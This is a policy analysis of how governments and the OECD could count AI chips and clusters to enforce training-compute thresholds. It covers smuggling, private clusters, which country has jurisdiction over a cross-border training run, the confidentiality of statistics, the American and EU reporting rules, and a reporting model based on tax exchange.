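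Smuggled chips matter less for a training run if they are widely scattered. Many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds at a time, and 200 chips in each of 16 cities don't make a cluster. But some orders are much larger. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, which Epoch AI counts as 2,400 H100s. A training run on those chips could reach the EU threshold in four months. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the most advanced supercomputers. The comparison helps convey the scale of smuggling, but it doesn't mean that the chips are all in one place.

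Private clusters cause a different error, because their owners can obey the law and still publish nothing. Prabhakar and colleagues found that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of these clusters or show how fully they are used. The researchers therefore list the facilities they can document and, rightly, do not call the result a national total. If a company opened a private cluster of 32,000 H100s, the OECD's figures would not change, even though Nvidia's sales would include the chips, electricity use would rise by about 50 MW, and analysts might find the building in satellite images.

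### What totals can and cannot support

The table compares national totals with estimates for individual sites, such as those for Horinger.

| A regulator's question | National total | Estimates for individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone here do a threshold run? | Can rule out countries with very few chips, if the count is complete | Usually yes |
| Is a developer's declaration plausible? | Rarely | Often, if the developer names the site |
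| Does the threshold catch too many runs? | Helps, mainly through the trend | Helps |
| Is a run under way? | No | Can suggest that a site is busy |
| Who is training the model, and for what? | No | Often the owner, less often the user, almost never the purpose |

National figures are most useful for ruling out countries with little compute. A country with fewer than 800 H100-equivalents could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year, so an international inspectorate with few staff could reasonably inspect other countries first. But it would need a count that included private and smuggled chips. The threshold does not help narrow down large countries because they all exceed it many times over, so a regulator has to list individual sites instead.

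Checking declarations is probably the most practical use. Suppose a developer reports a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that took 60 days at a site with 40,000 H100s. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would have had to run at about 98% of their rated speed, which no large training run achieves. The regulator could ask whether the developer had used a second site, trained with 8-bit numbers or miscalculated. Because site estimates are often wrong by a factor of 1.4, smaller discrepancies would prove little.

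The check hardly works against a developer that underreports its compute. If a company at Horinger declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, the site could have done that much in three days. The site's size would not show what the chips did for the rest of the year.

Totals can also help a government judge whether a threshold is still set at the right level. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of the world's compute goes into training models for release. At that share, the stock in January 2026 could complete about 750 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. This is a very loose upper limit, because developers put much of their training compute into a few far larger runs. Kumar and Manning expected only 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028.

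Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 would need about two and a half days. A threshold that the largest site can reach that quickly no longer separates frontier training runs from the rest, though it may still be worth keeping for other reasons.

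A list of countries unable to do a threshold run, if based on old totals, could be badly out of date after 18 months. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, it would be about four times as large after 18 months.

Even a perfect count of chips would not identify the developer behind a training run. Epoch AI, which tracks who owns the world's AI chips in *AI Chip Owners*, warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX's AI business, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. For many other sites, the agreement between owner and user is secret.

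The purpose of the computing is even harder to establish from outside. Huawei designed the servers at Horinger for both training and running large models, and the campus probably has many customers. An analyst can see in a satellite image that the fans are turning, but they turn in much the same way whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

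## Whose compute it is, and who can be made to report it

A government that cannot tell from outside who is using a data centre can demand the billing and usage records, if it has legal power over the operator or the customer. Several countries might have that power, including the one where the chips are located.

### What counts as domestic compute

In the blueprint, the OECD left governments to decide whether compute is domestic when a foreign company owns it or when it is in another country. Spain, for example, would have to decide whether to count an American company's data centre in Spain and chips that a Spanish university rents in Ireland.

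Which compute a country should count depends on what its officials want to know. If Spain is planning its electricity grid, it should count the American data centre and ignore the chips in Ireland. If it wants to know whether its researchers have enough compute, it should count the chips in Ireland too. But if Ireland counts chips by location and Spain counts them by use, the same chips appear in both totals.

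Shared machines are also hard to assign to one country. The supercomputer LUMI is in Finland, but a group of European countries helped pay for it and shares its computing time. Counting all of it as Finnish would overstate what Finnish researchers can use.

In their method for the OECD, Lehdonvirta and colleagues assign each cloud region to the country it is in. This rule suits statistics because location is easy to check and no region belongs to two countries. But it leaves out ownership, which may matter more to a regulator because the owner has the records.

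### Territory, operators and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) studied "compute sovereignty", a loose political term for a country's control over the AI compute it depends on. They divided it into three levels: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

The study's nine cloud providers had 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 where providers offered chips suitable for training and nine where they offered only inference chips. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips from these providers, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the number of regions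 that each group of companies runs.

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) |
| AI cloud regions its companies run anywhere | 87 | 39 | 6 |
| Domestic supplier of the AI chips | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU has slightly more regions on its territory than the United States. But European companies run only six of the 132 regions, so non-European companies must run at least 21 of the 27 in the EU. American companies run 87 regions, at least 61 of them outside the United States.

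Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a data graphic based on the study, puts the share of American chipmakers at over 95%. The study does not count chips, so this is probably a share of cloud regions. The result also depends on whether "supplier" means the chip's designer or its manufacturer. American companies design most of the chips, but the OECD cites a statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators are made with the Taiwanese company's technology. If the supplier is the manufacturer, the United States also depends on a foreign supplier.

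Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestic data centres run by their own companies. The researchers add that their census leaves out small local providers, so some countries probably have more control than it shows. They don't claim that any one level is the right one. The operator's nationality is probably the most useful level for oversight, because governments can make operators keep records of training runs.

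These counts do not reflect the size of data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to correct for this by weighting data centres by investment. They reviewed 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported use in AI, American companies' share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by domestic companies from countries other than China made up only 11% of the total value.

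These figures are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share of the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and some of the planned projects may never be built.

Still, one government might have legal reach over most of the world's compute capacity. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of it is in the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the rest, the US government may have a legal claim over about 76% of the total (54 + 0.48 × 46).

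This claim rests on two principles of international law. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China already have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

European politicians disagree about how much ownership should matter. ICLE, an American think tank, argues that the EU's planned law on cloud computing and AI should be based on the risks of each use and not exclude providers because of their nationality. It points out that Europe has no alternative to the American suppliers of frontier compute. That is a fair point about buying services, but the US government can still make legal demands on a data centre in Frankfurt if an American company runs it.

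### A training run that crosses borders

Suppose a developer in country A rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days to train a model. The data centre is in country B, and the cloud company that owns it has its headquarters in country C. None of the three countries is in the EU. The training run takes 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then sells the model in the EU.

The OECD's data would show, at most, that B has a zone with H100s, which would have been true without the run. If the provider had reserved the machines for this developer and did not list them, the data would not show even that. B's recorded electricity use would rise by about 45 GWh. In its trade statistics, A would record an import of services from B if the developer signed the contract with the cloud company's subsidiary there, or from C if it signed with the head office. No country's statistics would record the 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

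Several governments could nevertheless claim a right to ask about it.

| Government | Connection to the run | What it could demand, if it has a suitable law |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer is based there | The developer's own account of the run |
| B | The chips are there | Entry to the building and records kept there |
| C | The cloud company is based there | Billing and usage records |
| EU | The model is on sale there | Notification and technical documentation |
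| United States | An American company designed the chips | Conditions on their export and use |

The EU is the only jurisdiction certain to have a law that covers this run, because the total is above 10²⁵ FLOP and the model is on the EU market. The developer has to notify the European Commission and, since it is based elsewhere, appoint a representative in the EU who answers to the authorities. California's law would not apply even if A were the United States, because the run is below 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU would therefore have the clearest right to know about the run, although none of the training took place there and the chips would count towards B's compute.

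If the developer sold the model only outside the EU, that right would no longer apply, and reporting could be required only if A, B or C had passed its own law.

The American claim is less certain. On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department also issued a policy statement on controls that may apply to chips used to train AI models, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Export controls can still apply to a chip after it goes abroad, but they mostly concern particular buyers and uses, so an ordinary commercial training run in a friendly country might not break any of them.

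Claims can also conflict. C might order the cloud company to hand over its customer's records while B's privacy law forbids it. Richardson and colleagues note that a legal claim gives a government real control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates, or the countries have an agreement.

### Which data a regulator may use

The OECD's cloud data avoid these conflicts because they contain nothing confidential, so a regulator is free to use every figure. But they don't include the number of chips.

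Companies with something to hide can decline to give that number in a voluntary survey. Many respondents to the OECD's 2022 survey did not even say whether they measured their compute.

National statistical offices have more power because businesses in many countries are legally required to answer their surveys. Such an office could in principle make every data centre operator report its chips. Existing business statistics are not much help. The OECD's *Measuring cloud services use by businesses* (2021) tried to estimate spending on cloud services from them, but had to rely on broad product categories that also include other things, and concluded that the data needed to improve.

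Even if a statistical office collected the number of chips, a regulator would normally not be allowed to see any one company's answer. The sixth of the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, requires statistical agencies to keep data on individual people and companies strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. The OECD's 2015 recommendation on good statistical practice also calls on governments to guarantee this confidentiality by law. Neither text is binding in itself, but many countries have made the rule part of their own law.

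The rule exists because companies answer more honestly if the tax office or a competitor will never see their answers. If a statistical office passed its returns to an AI regulator, companies might become more guarded in other surveys too. A regulator can therefore use the published national total, but not the company returns used to calculate it.

Sometimes the office can't publish the total either. Suppose a country has three operators, with 40,000, 5,000 and 1,000 chips, and the office publishes the total of 46,000. The second operator can subtract its own 5,000 and learn that its largest competitor has no more than 41,000, which is within 3% of the true number. Statistical offices often withhold a figure when one or two companies dominate it. AI compute is so concentrated that this could easily happen in a small country, especially where one company owns most of the chips.

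Confidentiality does not stop a regulator from passing information to a statistical office. The UN principles let statisticians use administrative records, such as tax returns, and the OECD's recommendation encourages governments to give them access. A regulator that collects chip counts under its own legal powers can pass the returns to the statistical office, which can publish a total. If the statistical office collects them first, the regulator has to collect the counts again. A government that wants one set of returns for both planning and oversight should therefore have the regulator collect them.

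This complicates the OECD's plans. The OECD could learn much more by persuading companies to disclose the size of their clusters in confidence, but a regulator could not then use the most valuable part of what they disclosed.

### The American attempts

The United States came closest to making owners of large AI clusters report them regularly. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the reporting provisions of President Biden's 2023 order. The rule would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large clusters to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with no changes.

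The bureau relied for its authority on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence. The act lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of the country's industrial base, but the OECD has none of these powers.

The bureau wanted the data for planning as well as oversight. It wanted to know how many American companies could build advanced models, so that the government could decide whether to stimulate their development. It also wanted the results of safety tests, including any sign that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In its own announcement, the bureau stressed safety, protection against cyberattacks and misuse by foreign adversaries. The reports would have been confidential, but officials could have used them to decide policy. The rule on official statistics would not allow individual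 returns to be used that way.

Part of this system had already operated, and its results suggest that a government with the legal power to ask can get answers within months. On 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers of advanced models. By September, major developers and compute providers had submitted their first answers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

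The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described it as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

The government has also tried to get reports in exchange for chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the January 2025 rule would have let providers in most countries exceed the national cap if they met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. Those reports could have provided data on clusters outside the United States, but the rule never took effect.

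In early 2026 the department drafted another export rule, with licence tiers based on the computing capacity a buyer planned. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft treated shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips as relatively modest. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 such chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. A former official told Freifeld (2026) of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration.

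In October 2026, the White House made another kind of report compulsory when it told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. Companies also report incidents only after something has gone wrong, whereas they would report a new cluster before anyone had trained a model on it.

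A bill in Congress might produce some data on clusters as a by-product. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a proposal by two members of the House to make AI data centres above 50 MW report their environmental footprint every year. An H100 cluster needs about 50 MW to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but a cluster of newer B200s could do the same run with about 30 MW, which is below the reporting threshold. The bill has also not become law, and an environmental agency would receive the reports.

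### What the EU can ask for

The EU's duty to notify has lasted longer than any of the American proposals. Developers must also include the computing resources used for training in their technical documentation. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, though the list can omit trade secrets.

These duties apply wherever the developer trained the model, which is a big advantage for the EU because it has few large cloud providers of its own. But they cover only models, so a company that has built a huge cluster and not yet trained anything on it has nothing to notify under this part of the act. The EU's energy reports may cover the cluster, but only if it is in Europe.

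Other governments have chosen gentler methods. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. This may work well with companies that care about their reputation in Japan, but it is unlikely to get much information from a developer that has decided to keep a training run secret.

### Two reporting systems that the OECD helps run

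The OECD already manages a reporting system for AI developers. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process code. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions on how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

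Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Getting direct competitors to answer the same questions in public was an achievement. But the answers are hard to compare because they mostly describe policies, and the OECD does not audit them. Companies can also decline to take part. The OECD could easily add a question about training compute, and some companies might answer it, but a regulator could not rely on the result.

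The OECD's country-by-country tax reporting has much more force. Since 2016, multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million have had to report their revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets for each country they operate in. A group normally files one report with the government of its home country, which shares it with the other countries concerned. The OECD designed the form and the agreements for exchanging it, but the duty to file comes from national law, and national tax authorities can penalize companies that don't file.

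A similar system would suit compute quite well. A cloud company with clusters in five countries would tell its home government how many chips it had in each, and that government would pass the report to the other four. In the case above, B would learn from C what the cloud company had on B's territory. American and Chinese companies run 126 of the 132 AI cloud regions in the sovereignty study, so reports to two governments would cover nearly all of them. Because the duty to report would apply to companies, it could also cover private clusters that no provider advertises.

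The tax system also shows what limits governments might insist on in return. Tax authorities may use the reports only to assess the risk of tax avoidance and for economic and statistical analysis. They can't raise a company's tax bill based on the report alone, though they can use it to decide whom to investigate. An AI regulator could accept a similar restriction, since it would mainly need to know which operators to question.

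Delay would be a bigger problem. The OECD published the first statistics from the tax reports, for 2016, in July 2020, three and a half years after that year ended. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 25-fold in that time. Governments exchange the underlying reports sooner, but a yearly return would still be too slow to catch a 90-day training run. The American proposal for quarterly reports with six months' notice had much better timing.

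### How much the OECD should do

The best reason to involve the OECD is that somebody has to write common definitions. If one government counts chips, another counts megawatts and a third counts cloud regions, their regulators can't add up the reports or notice when a company has told them different things. The OECD has spent five years on these problems, and its members are used to giving it figures in a common format. Under its founding convention, they have also agreed to give it the information it needs for its work, although this binds governments and not companies.

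The OECD's membership also covers most of the compute, because it includes the United States, Japan, South Korea, the UK and much of the EU. Governments that distrust one another's regulators might still accept a common reporting form from an organisation that cannot fine their companies.

The IEA is a precedent for something stronger. Governments created it within the OECD in 1974, after the oil crisis, and its treaty obliges members to hold emergency oil stocks and supply data on the oil market. People who compare compute with oil, as Jack Clark did in 2021 and Lehdonvirta has done since, could cite it as a model. But it took a severe shortage to produce that treaty, and no proposal for an equivalent for AI chips has the backing of the large producers.

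The objections are serious. The OECD has no inspectors, so it would depend on national governments to find false reports, and a government that wanted to protect its leading AI company might not investigate thoroughly. Companies are already secretive about their clusters. If they thought the OECD was working for regulators, they might stop helping with its ordinary statistics, and planners would lose data while overseers gained little.

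The OECD seems better suited to designing the reports than to collecting or enforcing them. National regulators could require companies to file them, and the OECD could maintain the definitions, arrange the exchange of reports and publish totals. This is roughly how the tax reports work, and it would leave inspection to bodies with the legal power to do it.

China would be the hardest gap to close, since it is not an OECD member. Membership is not essential, because China did sign the agreement on exchanging tax reports in 2016. But it had an obvious interest in seeing what foreign multinationals earned on its territory. It has a less obvious interest in telling other governments where its largest AI clusters are, especially while the United States is trying to limit the chips it can buy.
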